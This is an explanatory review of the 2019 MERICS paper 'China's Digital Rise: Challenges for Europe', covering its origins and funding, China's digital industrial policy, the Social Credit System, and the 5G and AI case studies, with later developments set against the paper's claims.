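# The 2019 MERICS paper "China's Digital Rise: Challenges for Europe"

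## Who wrote the paper, who asked for it and why

*China's Digital Rise: Challenges for Europe*, by Kristin Shi-Kupfer and Mareike Ohlberg, is a 55-page study of China's digital economy, its technology policy and its use of digital tools to govern. The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, published it in April 2019 as number 7 in its Papers on China series. The study grew out of an earlier paper ordered by the European Commission's in-house think tank, and it ends with advice to the European Union and its member states.

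Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg argue that China's party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, drives the country's digital rise to gain economic growth, control at home and power abroad. Through companies that it both supports and steers, the party-state has brought China close to world leadership in several new technologies, although the country still depends on foreign chips and allocates much of its capital badly. A divided EU risks being trapped between China and the United States unless it builds a competitive digital industry and agrees on a common policy.

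The authors write that all sides could gain from Chinese innovation if it rested on open and reciprocal cooperation. Their worry is China's pursuit of self-reliance by replacing foreign core technologies with its own, because a China that no longer needed foreign partners would have less reason to deal with them on equal terms. In 2019 they saw more security risks than opportunities for cooperation, and said so in the title of their chapter on Europe.

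After an executive summary and a short introduction, the second chapter covers China's industrial plans and the ties between the party-state and technology companies, and the third covers digital control of companies and citizens. Four two-page case studies follow, on 5G (the fifth generation of mobile networks), artificial intelligence, blockchain (a way of keeping shared records without a central bookkeeper) and quantum technology. The fourth chapter is about Europe. The fifth outlines four scenarios and ends with 16 recommendations.

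The paper's notes are misnumbered from the 5G case study to the passage on smart cities in the fourth chapter. The source for a claim there is usually in the note after the one cited.

### MERICS and its money

Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, set up MERICS on 15 November 2013. The foundation's chairman, Wolfgang Rohe, said in MERICS's tenth-anniversary press release, *Getting China right* (2023), that it did so because Germany had no institution whose information about contemporary China was both academically sound and useful in practice. By then the foundation had put 33 million euros into the institute.

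The foundation remains the sole shareholder and names one member of the advisory board. According to the undated *Governance* page on MERICS's website, it was also the only funder from 2013 to 2018, and the institute began to look for public and private co-funding in 2019, the year of the paper. The request from Brussels therefore came in the last months when the foundation was the only funder. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg do not mention a fee for the paper.

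MERICS's mix of funding has since changed a good deal. For 2024, its *Transparency* puts the foundation's share at 52.6 percent of a budget of just under 4 million euros, and lists German ministries, two British government departments and the European Commission among the other sponsors. MERICS says that it refuses money from anyone who seeks to control its findings, keeps sole editorial control and does not lobby for or against particular laws. MERICS set these rules itself, and the Commission now both funds the institute and receives its advice. Their connection was weaker in 2018 and 2019, though the paper began with a request from inside the Commission.

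On 22 March 2021, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) responded to EU sanctions over Xinjiang by sanctioning ten people and four institutions, including MERICS. It accused them of spreading "lies and disinformation" but named no publication. MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations. Table.Media reported in *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025) that MERICS was still under sanctions on 1 May 2025, after Beijing had lifted those on sitting members of the European Parliament. A partial easing followed that July.

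### The two authors

Kristin Shi-Kupfer headed MERICS's research on politics, society and the media when the paper came out. She had studied sinology and political science in Trier, Shanghai and Henan, according to the University of Trier's *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, and had written her doctoral thesis at Bochum on spiritual and religious groups in China after 1978. From 2007 to 2011 she reported from Beijing for German-language media. By 2019 she worked mainly on digital politics, ideology, media policy and human rights, and she sat on the expert committee of a German-Chinese innovation platform under Germany's research ministry. The paper's exhibit comparing data protection law in the EU, the United States and China comes from policy briefs she and George Chen had prepared for that platform.

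Kristin Shi-Kupfer led the research area until September 2020, according to MERICS's page on her, and is now professor of sinology at Trier and a senior associate fellow of the institute. *China's Digital Rise* recommended watching what Chinese experts argue about online, since their disagreements can reveal weaknesses that official plans conceal. She followed a similar line in a report on China's domestic debates, which she wrote with Alexander Davey, Christina Sadeler and Wutao Wen and which MERICS published in November 2025.

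Mareike Ohlberg, then a research associate at MERICS, worked on local politics, official media policy, Hong Kong and Taiwan. She had written her thesis at Heidelberg on how China's propaganda abroad had changed since 1978, and had held postdoctoral posts at Harvard and in Taipei. In 2017 she co-wrote a MERICS study on the Social Credit System, a set of Chinese databases, blacklists and pilot ratings meant to enforce laws and party-state targets. That study stressed how much of the system consisted of local experiments, and the 2019 paper also describes a patchwork of separate schemes.

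Ohlberg is now a senior fellow at the German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, where she leads the Stockholm China Forum. The fund's page *Mareike Ohlberg* also lists *Hidden Hand* (2020), her book with Clive Hamilton about the Communist Party's efforts to gain influence around the world. She advises the Inter-Parliamentary Alliance on China, a network of legislators, according to its page *Dr. Mareike Ohlberg*. In February 2020 she and Jessica Batke wrote in *Foreign Policy* about the Western technology behind surveillance in Xinjiang. A year earlier, *China's Digital Rise* had urged the EU to close gaps in its export controls so that European companies would not help build such systems.

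Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg are both China scholars who specialise in politics, media and propaganda, so the chapter on digital control fell within their expertise. For the technology case studies they relied heavily on press reports and on consultancies such as Deloitte, EY and PwC, and those pages are only as reliable as the figures taken from these sources. They thank three MERICS colleagues, Yishu Mao, Anna Holzmann and Helena Legarda, for research and for drafting parts of the text, and Samantha Hoffman, a former visiting fellow, for her expertise. Hoffman had written on social credit as a means of political control, and the paper cites her work.

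### The request from Brussels

In autumn 2018 the European Political Strategy Centre (EPSC), the European Commission's in-house think tank, commissioned a foresight paper from Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg. A foresight paper describes several possible futures so that officials can prepare for more than one. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg say that their study "is based on" this earlier paper, and they take sole responsibility for any errors. Commissioning the earlier paper does not mean that the EPSC requested the study's 16 recommendations or agreed with them.

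Participants in a workshop at MERICS on 2 October 2018 discussed the question "How will China impact the digital environment in Europe in 2030?" The acknowledgements name eight outside participants, who joined MERICS staff. Luís Viegas Cardoso came from the EPSC and Fanny Ries from the German defence ministry. Industry participants included Nabil Alsabah of Bitkom, the German digital industry association, Svenja Falk of the consultancy Accenture's research arm, and Hauke Gierow of the security software company G DATA. The others were Séverine Arsène of the University of Hong Kong, Helmut Kranzmaier of Infinitec and Qin Liwen of Trends Eurasia. Nobody on the list came from Huawei, Alibaba or the other large Chinese companies whose plans were discussed.

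The workshop was about scenarios, and the scenarios in the published paper probably come from it. The paper dropped the year 2030, however, and gives no date for the four scenarios in its final chapter, so nobody can say when one of them should have come true.

The authors also recorded in the notes when they opened each online source. They opened most of the sources on China's cyber security law, the Social Credit System and smart cities between September and November 2018, around the time of the commission. They opened all of those for the case studies on blockchain and quantum technology between January and March 2019, so these two case studies, at least in their present form, were probably late additions for the public version.

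### The hearing of December 2018

The EPSC also pursued the wider question through a two-hour hearing on 17 December 2018, at the Commission's Berlaymont headquarters, on how Europe could protect its strategic interests in the digital age. Its *Report from the High-Level Hearing 'Strategic Autonomy in the Digital Age'* describes the concern that Europe's industrial and technological base had weakened, that some sectors relied too heavily on components from outside the EU, and that the line between civilian and military technology had blurred, so a gap in digital technology could become a gap in defence.

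Ann Mettler, the head of the EPSC, and the policy analyst Lewin Schmitt put six questions to five experts, who had received them in advance. The first included a request to declare any conflict of interest. The others covered trends in technology, dependence on suppliers, what drove Europe's capabilities, and what the EU should do. None of the experts came from MERICS. The EPSC said its questions did not indicate the Commission's views.

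China still came up. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, wanted stronger measures to stop Chinese firms from buying advanced European technology companies, and accused China of forced technology transfer, subsidies and intellectual property theft. Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, director of the European Centre for International Political Economy in Brussels, said China's National Intelligence Law lets the government compel citizens and organisations to work with its intelligence services. Lucas Kello, a political scientist at Oxford, described how a contractor or foreign agent might hide malicious code in equipment before delivery and activate it years later, during a diplomatic or military crisis.

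Uku Särekanno spoke as an official who had to act on such warnings. His agency, the Estonian Information System Authority, was under growing pressure to blacklist products on security grounds, and he wanted a more coordinated European approach. The fifth speaker, Bridget Kenyon of the security company Thales eSecurity, talked more about organised crime than about states.

Much of what Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg published four months later had already come up at the hearing, including supply chain risks, the intelligence law, unfair industrial policy and the call for a joint European response. If a later EU document includes one of these concerns, that doesn't necessarily show the paper's influence, because people in Brussels could have come across the concern elsewhere.

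### Strategic autonomy and digital sovereignty

The paper and the title of the hearing both use the phrase "strategic autonomy", which is the EU's aim of being able to act on its own interests without other powers using its dependence on them to coerce it. The idea comes from security and defence policy and covers more than technology. Digital sovereignty is narrower. It is Europe's ability to make its own choices about the digital technology, data and rules it depends on. A European city that could not change its cloud provider without shutting down its public services would lack digital sovereignty. If the EU then dropped a trade complaint for fear that the provider's home government would cut off the service, the EU would also lack strategic autonomy.

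People use both terms loosely. Kenyon told the hearing that strategic autonomy was "slippery" because its meaning depended on the reader.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg call for a "strategically autonomous" digital policy but never use the term "digital sovereignty". They mention sovereignty only as a Chinese idea, in the phrases "cyber sovereignty" and "internet sovereignty", which refer to a state's claim to control the internet within its borders. They do not define strategic autonomy, but their advice makes the meaning fairly clear. They want Europe to strengthen its own industry and secure its supply chains "among trusted partners", in closer alignment with the United States, Japan and South Korea. Europe would still depend on others but choose them more carefully. They can therefore recommend autonomy for Europe while criticising self-reliance in China, although a reader in Beijing might see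 less difference between the two than they do.

### Spring 2019

By the time the paper appeared, the debate was dominated by Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, which wanted to supply Europe's 5G networks. The United States, which had already moved against the company, as had Australia and New Zealand, was pressing European governments to keep it out. Several European intelligence agencies had issued warnings, but Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg observe that most European governments avoided debating an outright ban. No one had produced public proof that Huawei spied for the Chinese government. The agencies worried more about data flows they could not reliably detect, and about whether a Chinese company could refuse a request from its own government.

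The Commission had also changed its tone towards China. On 12 March 2019, it and the EU's foreign policy chief published a strategy paper that described China as a partner for cooperation, an economic competitor and a "systemic rival" promoting a different model of government. On 26 March, the Commission recommended that member states assess the security risks in their 5G networks and pool the results. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg were able to include this recommendation in their paper, and they advised the EU to use it as a "blueprint" for joint risk assessments and for measures against cyberattacks.

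MERICS (2019) was promoting the new study in a podcast by 8 April, so the published paper came too late to shape either of the Commission's March documents. The forerunner might have reached officials earlier, but "China's Digital Rise" does not claim that it influenced them.

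## How the party-state steers digital companies and uses digital control

### Coordination from the top

Many bodies share responsibility for digital policy in China. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy, the Ministry of Public Security deals with cybercrime, and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, coordinates between sectors. In the second chapter, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg explain that the leadership tries to align these bodies through leading small groups, committees in which senior politicians set priorities across ministries. The party had recently raised two of these groups to central commissions, which gave them more power to enforce decisions. Xi Jinping chairs both commissions, one for cyberspace and one for civil-military integration, the policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian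 and military bodies.

Disagreements remained. The NDRC and the state-owned manufacturers leaned towards self-reliance, while newer industries wanted foreign capital and a place in global supply chains. Government departments were also reluctant to share data with each other. The "strong policy coordination" described in the executive summary therefore reflects what the leadership wanted more than how the ministries behaved.

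The central plan was Made in China 2025, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in May 2015 for ten core industries. A revised 2017 technical roadmap gave more weight to 5G, artificial intelligence and quantum computing and raised several targets. China's own Beidou satellites, for example, were to meet all domestic demand for satellite positioning. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg illustrate the push for self-reliance with a chart of targets for mobile phones, chips, servers and network equipment. These targets are shares of the world market, which don't measure self-reliance, because a country can sell a large share of the world's phones and still import the chips inside them.

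### Four levers

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg sort the party-state's influence on digital companies into party work, government support, regulation and financing. Party work includes setting up party committees inside companies and bringing entrepreneurs into political institutions. The party can use these ties to press companies to promote projects such as the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure abroad.

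Government support ranges from tax breaks and public contracts to a place in a "national team" of favoured companies. The state also let companies run trial credit-scoring schemes, the best known of which was Sesame Credit, from Alibaba's financial affiliate. But the People's Bank of China eventually refused the company a credit licence, according to Brussee in *China's social credit score*.

Regulators helped companies mainly by intervening little. They enforced rules late or loosely, in line with the unofficial slogan "First develop, then regulate", and online retail grew for years before a comprehensive e-commerce law took effect on 1 January 2019. That law made platforms liable for counterfeit goods that other traders sold on their sites.

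"China's Digital Rise" lists bank loans, state-backed venture capital and "special management shares" as forms of financing. With special management shares, the government buys 1 to 2 percent of a listed company. Such a small stake matters because of the rights that come with it. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and named one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance was not listed, so the method was not limited to the listed companies the paper describes.

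The list in "China's Digital Rise" shows what the party-state can do, but not how often it used each method or whether companies ever resisted. The paper acknowledges that party influence among start-ups, investment funds, local governments and the military can be "hard-to-impossible" to trace.

### From a protected market to Europe

Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, China's giants in search, online retail and messaging, owed their rise to protection from foreign competition and access to foreign capital. The party-state kept foreign rivals out, which left the companies a huge home market; by 2017 China accounted for 42 percent of world e-commerce. It also let them list on foreign stock exchanges, so foreign investors helped pay for their growth. Alibaba raised 25 billion dollars in New York in 2014.

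Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also report that online shops and delivery services undercut each other on price, quality and working conditions. Officials also worried about Alibaba's independence. Foreign experts who helped draft the e-commerce law reported that the company's separate customs arrangements, and even its security guards, troubled officials.

"China's Digital Rise" maps thirteen "selected investments" in Europe by Chinese companies in e-commerce, logistics and payments. Twelve are listed under Alibaba and one under its rival JD.com. They include the acquisition of WorldFirst, a British payments company, but five are partnerships and one is only talks about a logistics centre in Bulgaria. The payment partnerships, with ePassi in Finland, Vipps in Norway and Wirecard in Germany among others, mainly let Chinese tourists pay in European shops with Alibaba's app. Wirecard collapsed in an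 accounting scandal in 2020.

Alibaba's logistics hub at Liège airport in Belgium was a larger commitment. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg feared that Chinese state support would let such services undercut European competitors, though they wrote only that the state "potentially" subsidised them and gave no figures. They linked the hub to the Electronic World Trade Platform (eWTP), Alibaba's government-backed scheme to ease cross-border online trade, which had begun in South East Asia and Rwanda. They warned that European governments that joined might get only limited access to China's market, while Chinese companies benefited fully from Europe's openness. They also wanted the EU to examine where the data went. In 2023, Belgium's state security service confirmed that it was watching the hub for possible espionage. Alibaba denied any wrongdoing.

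The authors did see some benefit for European customers, since Chinese platforms could offer an alternative to the dominant American ones.

### Chips, waste and party control

In April 2018, the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and soon had to halt its main operations. The ban ended in July, after ZTE paid a $1 billion fine and replaced its board. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write in their executive summary that the United States only "threatened" a ban, but their main text correctly describes a temporary one. They take the case as evidence that dependence on foreign technology could endanger even a large Chinese company.

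China's dependence on foreign technology went well beyond ZTE. MERICS's *China's digital platform economy*, with data up to December 2019, found that China imported up to 90 percent of the chips it needed and almost 80 percent of its high-end sensors, and that more than 90 percent of the high-end industrial software it used was foreign.

By 2025 China had caught up in several fields. *The Trade-offs of Innovating in China in Times of Global Technology Rivalry* (Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which Beijing courts foreign companies whose technology is strategic and ahead of China's. Once a Chinese competitor is good enough, Beijing tilts the market in its favour and the foreign company loses ground. This has happened in high-speed rail, 5G equipment and electric vehicles, and the same is happening with older types of chip and some industrial software. Beijing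 still courts foreign suppliers in the semiconductor industry, which suggests that the weakness of 2018 has shrunk but not disappeared.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also expected wasteful funding to hold back innovation. Chinese chip specialists had made the same point in public debate, complaining that the state pushed too fast for marketable products. The waste has been expensive for China, but it has not prevented technical progress. Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter still count inefficient use of resources among China's weaknesses, but they explain how overbuilding can also help. More factories mean lower prices and a larger market share, and the revenue pays for further research, though profits are thin for everyone. In one survey they cite, 95 percent of companies in China felt high pressure from local competitors on price and only 11 percent on quality.

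The third warning in *China's Digital Rise* was that tighter party control over private companies "may ultimately hamper innovation". Eighteen months after the paper appeared, in October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulators in public. The following month, the regulators stopped the 37-billion-dollar share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest ever (Mulrenan, 2021, *Tech companies and investors respond to China's regulatory crackdown*). In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba a record 2.75 billion dollars for abusing its market power.

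The campaign spread to Tencent, the delivery company Meituan and the ride-hailing company Didi. In a timeline for the *South China Morning Post*, Lilian Zhang dates its end to July 2023, when Ant was fined nearly 1 billion dollars. By then the sector had lost 1.1 trillion dollars in market value, according to Inquirer's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech*. Ma's voting rights in Ant fell from more than 50 percent to 6.2 percent. Asia Times reported that the state had gained a veto over strategic decisions at the big platforms.

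Regulators had ordinary reasons to act, such as financial risk and abuse of market power, so party control does not explain the whole campaign. But its speed showed how much the companies had depended on official tolerance. The party-state had used loose regulation as one of the four levers, and it could tighten the rules within weeks.

The leadership later changed its tone, and in February 2025 Xi met leading private entrepreneurs, including Ma. In January, DeepSeek, a private company from Hangzhou, had released an AI model that came close to the best American ones. In June, Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter called China an innovation "powerhouse". Most of their examples come from manufacturing, which the crackdown largely spared, and nobody can know what the platforms would have built without the crackdown. Even so, tighter control has done more visible harm to founders and investors than to Chinese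 technology.

A State Council plan of March 2026 also encourages platforms to send more customers to sellers with good official credit records and to act together against those with bad ones.

### The Cyber Security Law and the data law of 2021

The third chapter begins with the Cyber Security Law, which it dates to July 2017, although the law took effect on 1 June. "China's Digital Rise" finds the law's broad definitions most worrying. Article 31 names several industries as critical infrastructure, then adds any others whose failure or loss of data might seriously endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest, which could include almost any industry. The term "network operator" is similarly vague and might cover any company that runs its own computer network.

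The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, could review products for critical infrastructure, and "China's Digital Rise" raised the concern that foreign suppliers would have to reveal their source code, the human-readable text of their programs. A competitor could use the code to copy a product, and an intelligence service could search it for weaknesses.

The law's data localisation rule, Article 37, requires only operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" on servers in China unless a transfer abroad passes a security assessment. Draft rules of 2017 would have gone further. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write as though the rule bound companies in general. Apple handed the running of its Chinese iCloud service to a company in Guizhou with close government ties, while the Taiwanese computer maker Asus left China's cloud storage market.

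"China's Digital Rise" predicted that foreign complaints might persuade Beijing to enforce the law flexibly, and to some extent it has. In March 2024 the regulator exempted many routine data transfers, such as those needed to book a hotel or manage staff abroad.

When "China's Digital Rise" was published in 2019, China had no general law on personal data. The paper notes that China's existing rules borrowed heavily from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation but did little to restrain the government. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, filled part of this gap. Companies now need consent or another legal ground to use personal data, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what a company holds on them. Fines can reach 5 percent of a company's annual turnover. In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined Didi about 1.2 billion dollars under this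 and other data laws, so the state has also used the new rules to discipline Chinese platforms.

The law also covers government bodies, which may use personal data only as far as their legal duties require. "China's Digital Rise" says that China's rules "fail to cover abuse" by officials, which is now formally out of date. The paper's deeper objection still holds, because officials need not inform people when doing so would hinder their work, and China has no independent courts to enforce the limits against the party.

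### The Social Credit System

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg are inconsistent about the Social Credit System. In the third chapter they write that people and companies "are to be assigned a score". In a table at the end of the fourth, they record that no nationwide scoring of individuals existed:

| Part of the system in 2019 | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| National blacklists | Yes, for unpaid debts | Yes, for offences such as unsafe production |
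| Nationwide scores | No | Only in fields such as tax and customs |
| Commercial scoring trials | Yes, but voluntary | In specific fields |
| Local scoring trials | In several cities | In several cities and provinces |

The sentence describes a plan and the table describes the situation in 2019, so both could be true. But the plan was less definite than the sentence implies. According to Brussee, the main blueprints did not mention scoring individuals on a large scale, and the State Council did not speak of exploring a "personal integrity score" until late 2016. "China's Digital Rise" was more careful than much of the press at the time and stated that the system would not be complete by 2020.

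Some local trials did come close to the popular image. Suining reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for online comments, and Rongcheng for littering and jaywalking. Chinese state media criticised several of the schemes, and in 2019 the central authorities ruled that low scores could not lead to penalties. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary in 2021 and kept only the rewards.

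MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* gives the fullest account of what remained. It draws on about 2,500 official documents and an examination of 28 model cities. In those cities, just over 700,000 people and companies were on blacklists, about 0.5 percent of the combined population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the entries concerned people who could pay a debt or court fine but refused. Few residents used the voluntary scores: about 15 percent had signed up in Hangzhou, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu. Officials often kept records in Excel spreadsheets, whereas the 2019 paper had described a "big-data-fuelled mechanism".

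Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg also expected the system to need data from private technology companies. The government instead kept these companies out of the official system for fear of a backlash, though some won contracts to build its databases.

Even a small system can treat people unfairly. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. One company ended up on the same list as billion-yuan defaulters over a fine of 600 yuan (less than 100 dollars).

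Most of China's political surveillance takes place outside the social credit system, through police camera networks and, in Xinjiang, a separate data platform for tracking residents. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg had warned that the state might link such projects to social credit, but MERICS later found a fairly clear division of labour between them and judged the police systems much more invasive than social credit.

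Scoring has gone further for companies. Lin and Milhaupt (2023), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, studied the first public scores in Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, which covered all 531 listed companies based there. Compliance with official rules and court judgments made up 45 percent of the score. Another 18.5 percent was for "social responsibility", which included government awards and party-approved donations. According to SCCEI's summary, *China's Corporate Social Credit System and Its Implications*, companies with political connections scored higher because they collected more points for social responsibility, not because they obeyed the law better. More profitable companies did not score higher. The finding comes from one province in the first year of scoring, but it suggests that a public score rewarding closeness to the party is a fifth lever, in addition to those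 listed in the 2019 paper.

Beijing is now making these grades uniform. The State Council's *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (2026), which also gave the platforms their new role, sets four grades from A to D. Authorities must reassess each company at least once a year and may consider its grade when awarding subsidies. The plan forbids them to use the grades to block market entry and gives companies a right to object. It also orders unauthorised local schemes to be removed by the end of 2026. Li (2026) reported in *Market entities' credit performance up* that tax ratings alone covered 54.67 million businesses in 2026.

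Individuals still have no such grade. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reports that the guidelines from spring 2025 don't include a universal score either. China published the first draft of a national social credit law in November 2022 but had not passed the law by January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*.

### What the authors feared for Europeans

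Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg expected the Social Credit System to include EU citizens living in China long term, both as individuals and as legal representatives of companies. Legal representatives have proved more exposed. MERICS found that foreign companies faced the same rules as Chinese ones, while the system had only occasionally affected foreign residents, mostly because of debts or because they were a company's legal representative. When an authority blacklists a company for a serious offence, it can also punish its legal representative.

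"China's Digital Rise" also raises concerns about political pressure and cites examples. In 2018 China's aviation authority threatened foreign airlines with entries in the industry's credit records unless they adopted Beijing's wording for Taiwan. Officials also tried to include political criteria in a credit assessment of German non-governmental organisations in China.

Another fear was that Chinese companies in Europe might collect data on people who never went to China and come under pressure to pass it to the Chinese government. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok 530 million euros, partly because staff in China had access to European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was as well protected there as in the EU. TikTok said the Chinese authorities had never asked it for such data, and the regulator did not find that they had obtained any.

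Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought that other countries, even European ones, might copy parts of the system. They compared it with SyRI, a Dutch program that combined government data to look for welfare fraud, and wrote that people in Europe had better legal means to challenge such tools. In February 2020, a court in The Hague halted SyRI because it violated the right to private life.

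## The evidence on 5G, AI, blockchain and quantum technology

In their four case studies, Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg rely mostly on counts, such as money announced, patents filed and network sites built. Some of these figures have held up well, but there is almost no evidence for the most striking one, 50 billion dollars for quantum research.

### 5G and its standards

In the spring of 2019, mobile operators were preparing to open their first 5G networks. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg write that China was the only country ahead of the 2020 schedule set by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Citing the consultancy Deloitte, they add that China had outspent the United States on 5G by 24 billion dollars since 2015. They also write that it planned to spend another 411 billion dollars by 2030, citing a 2017 article in the *South China Morning Post*.

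Deloitte had also counted network sites, where operators put their antennas. China had 14.1 per 10,000 people, compared with 8.7 in Germany, 4.7 in the United States and 17.4 in Japan. Deloitte published the count in 2018, before China's operators launched 5G, so it mostly covered older networks. The count was still relevant to 5G because China could start 5G on its existing 4G network, while American operators had to build new equipment for higher frequencies that are harder to control.

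"China's Digital Rise" was right about China's strength in equipment, where Chinese companies have since overtaken foreign ones. Some of the foreign companies that lost their place in the Chinese market kept research teams there to look for new technology, according to Groenewegen-Lau and Gunter.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg mistakenly describe 3GPP, the group that writes the 5G specifications, as part of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards*, it is a partnership of seven telecommunications standards bodies: two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. ISO is not one of them. The specifications have no legal standing until these bodies publish them as their own standards. ETSI, the European partner, provides the secretariat. 3GPP has around 2,000 delegates, according to ETSI's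 *Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP)*.

"China's Digital Rise" also claims that Chinese experts had taken the lead in 3GPP by submitting 40 percent of the standards and 32 percent of the documents. These percentages, apparently from the technology news site Technode, measure what the Chinese side proposed. They show a large, well-staffed effort but not how much of the final standard is Chinese, because 3GPP works by consensus and even the company that submits the most proposals has to persuade its rivals.

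"China's Digital Rise" warned that bans on Huawei might split the world into incompatible 5G standards. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that writes the 5G specifications, has stayed together. In December 2023 all seven of its bodies, including the Chinese and American ones, announced that 3GPP would also write the specifications for 6G, according to 3GPP's *Generations of Mobile Standards* (2023).

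China's wider push in standards bodies had mixed results. In 2011 it failed to win a majority in ISO for its alternative to Wi-Fi, but in June 2018 ISO members approved its reference architecture for the Internet of Things, a common design for networks of connected devices. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg count Chinese secretariats in 64 of 249 ISO committees and 9 of 82 at the International Electrotechnical Commission. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, was secretary-general of the ITU, but Chinese experts chaired only one of 11 study groups there. Beijing wanted to prevent other countries' standards from holding back Chinese products. Chinese experts cited the internet, where they thought American standards had slowed China's IT industry.

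### Huawei in European networks and cities

By 2017 Huawei had overtaken Ericsson as the world's largest supplier of mobile network equipment. "China's Digital Rise" also lists Huawei as the largest seller of mobile phones in 2018, but Samsung sold more. The EU's 5G Observatory listed 180 European 5G trials in March 2019, and 51 of them used Huawei equipment, more than any other maker's, though a trial does not commit an operator to buying anything. Ericsson and Nokia together had more trials than Huawei, so European operators had alternatives. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg doubted that these could compete on price.

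Huawei said that Chinese law did not oblige it to help the country's intelligence services, and cited work it had commissioned from international law firms. Many experts replied that the company would find it hard to refuse a request from Beijing. The authors agreed, citing the National Intelligence Law. Huawei's lawyers were interpreting the law, while its critics were partly asking a different question, whether a Chinese company could defy the party-state at all. Because China has no independent courts, a legal opinion could not reassure them.

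Inspecting the equipment was another possible safeguard. Britain had a centre that examined Huawei's products, but in summer 2018 its oversight board raised doubts about some of the company's security guarantees. That December the British operator BT decided to keep Huawei out of its 5G network and remove Huawei equipment from its older networks. Vodafone temporarily stopped using Huawei hardware in its core networks. The EU had no common approach yet to high-risk suppliers, which are equipment makers open to interference by a foreign state.

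Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg thought European governments had asked too few questions about "smart cities", in which one company may supply the network, the cloud storage and the cameras. In China such projects also serve the party's "social management" and make surveillance easier. In 2018 Huawei signed a memorandum with the German city of Duisburg on a "Rhine Cloud" for online government services, transport and connected devices. A second phase was to add 5G and Wi-Fi. Huawei also had a memorandum with Malta covering public safety and video analysis, and it provided a broadband system with video surveillance in Sardinia. In Belgrade it had begun installing cameras and analysis systems for the Serbian interior ministry.

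"China's Digital Rise" bases its account of these four deals on two Huawei web pages, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua and a German press release service. These sources are better evidence of what Huawei wanted to announce than of what the cities received. Belgrade is the only city where the paper reports that a surveillance project had moved from an agreement to its first phase.

On cyber-espionage, "China's Digital Rise" cites the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which had recorded 23 publicly known Chinese cyberattacks on Europe between 2005 and October 2018. Most targeted government institutions, and the Council classified all 23 as espionage.

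### Artificial intelligence

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg call this a "sputnik moment" for Chinese policymakers. In July 2017 the government published a plan to make China the world leader in AI theory, technology, standards and applications by 2030. Made in China 2025, published two years earlier, had set more gradual goals and stressed open-source software and cross-border cooperation. The authors saw China as torn between such cooperation and self-reliance.

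"China's Digital Rise" described China as well on track by the numbers. China filed 30,000 AI patent applications in 2018, 2.5 times as many as the United States, which it had overtaken in 2015. The 2018 figure must come from a March 2019 article in the *Nikkei Asian Review*, because the other article cited in the same note appeared in August 2018. Patent offices may reject applications, and even a granted patent may never be used. The figure shows that Chinese companies and institutes were working on AI on a large scale, but not whose work was better.

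The comparison of funds is weaker. "China's Digital Rise" twice contrasts France's national research fund of 1.5 billion euros with 13.5 billion for the city of Tianjin alone. In the second chapter, Tianjin itself announces the money, as in the headline of the cited Reuters report from May 2018. In the case study, "China" pledges it to Tianjin, which presents a city's plan as a national grant. The announcement was evidence of ambition, but it didn't establish how much Tianjin would raise, how quickly it would spend the money or how much would go to research, the purpose of the French fund.

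However, China had around 39,000 AI researchers, fewer than half as many as the United States, according to a 2018 study by Jeffrey Ding at Oxford. The government planned to set up at least 50 AI institutes by 2020 to train more. The only source the paper cites for this plan is a November 2010 article about a general talent plan, which is too old to document the target.

"China's Digital Rise" treated the favourable figures on AI with caution. China could collect data on a huge scale, which helped with practical, specific tasks such as facial recognition, and surveillance in Xinjiang gave its developers a testing ground. But the paper noted a debate about whether the volume of data still mattered so much. Chinese experts also warned that government overinvestment could create an "AI bubble". The paper described a lack of skilled people and dependence on foreign chips as the two biggest obstacles.

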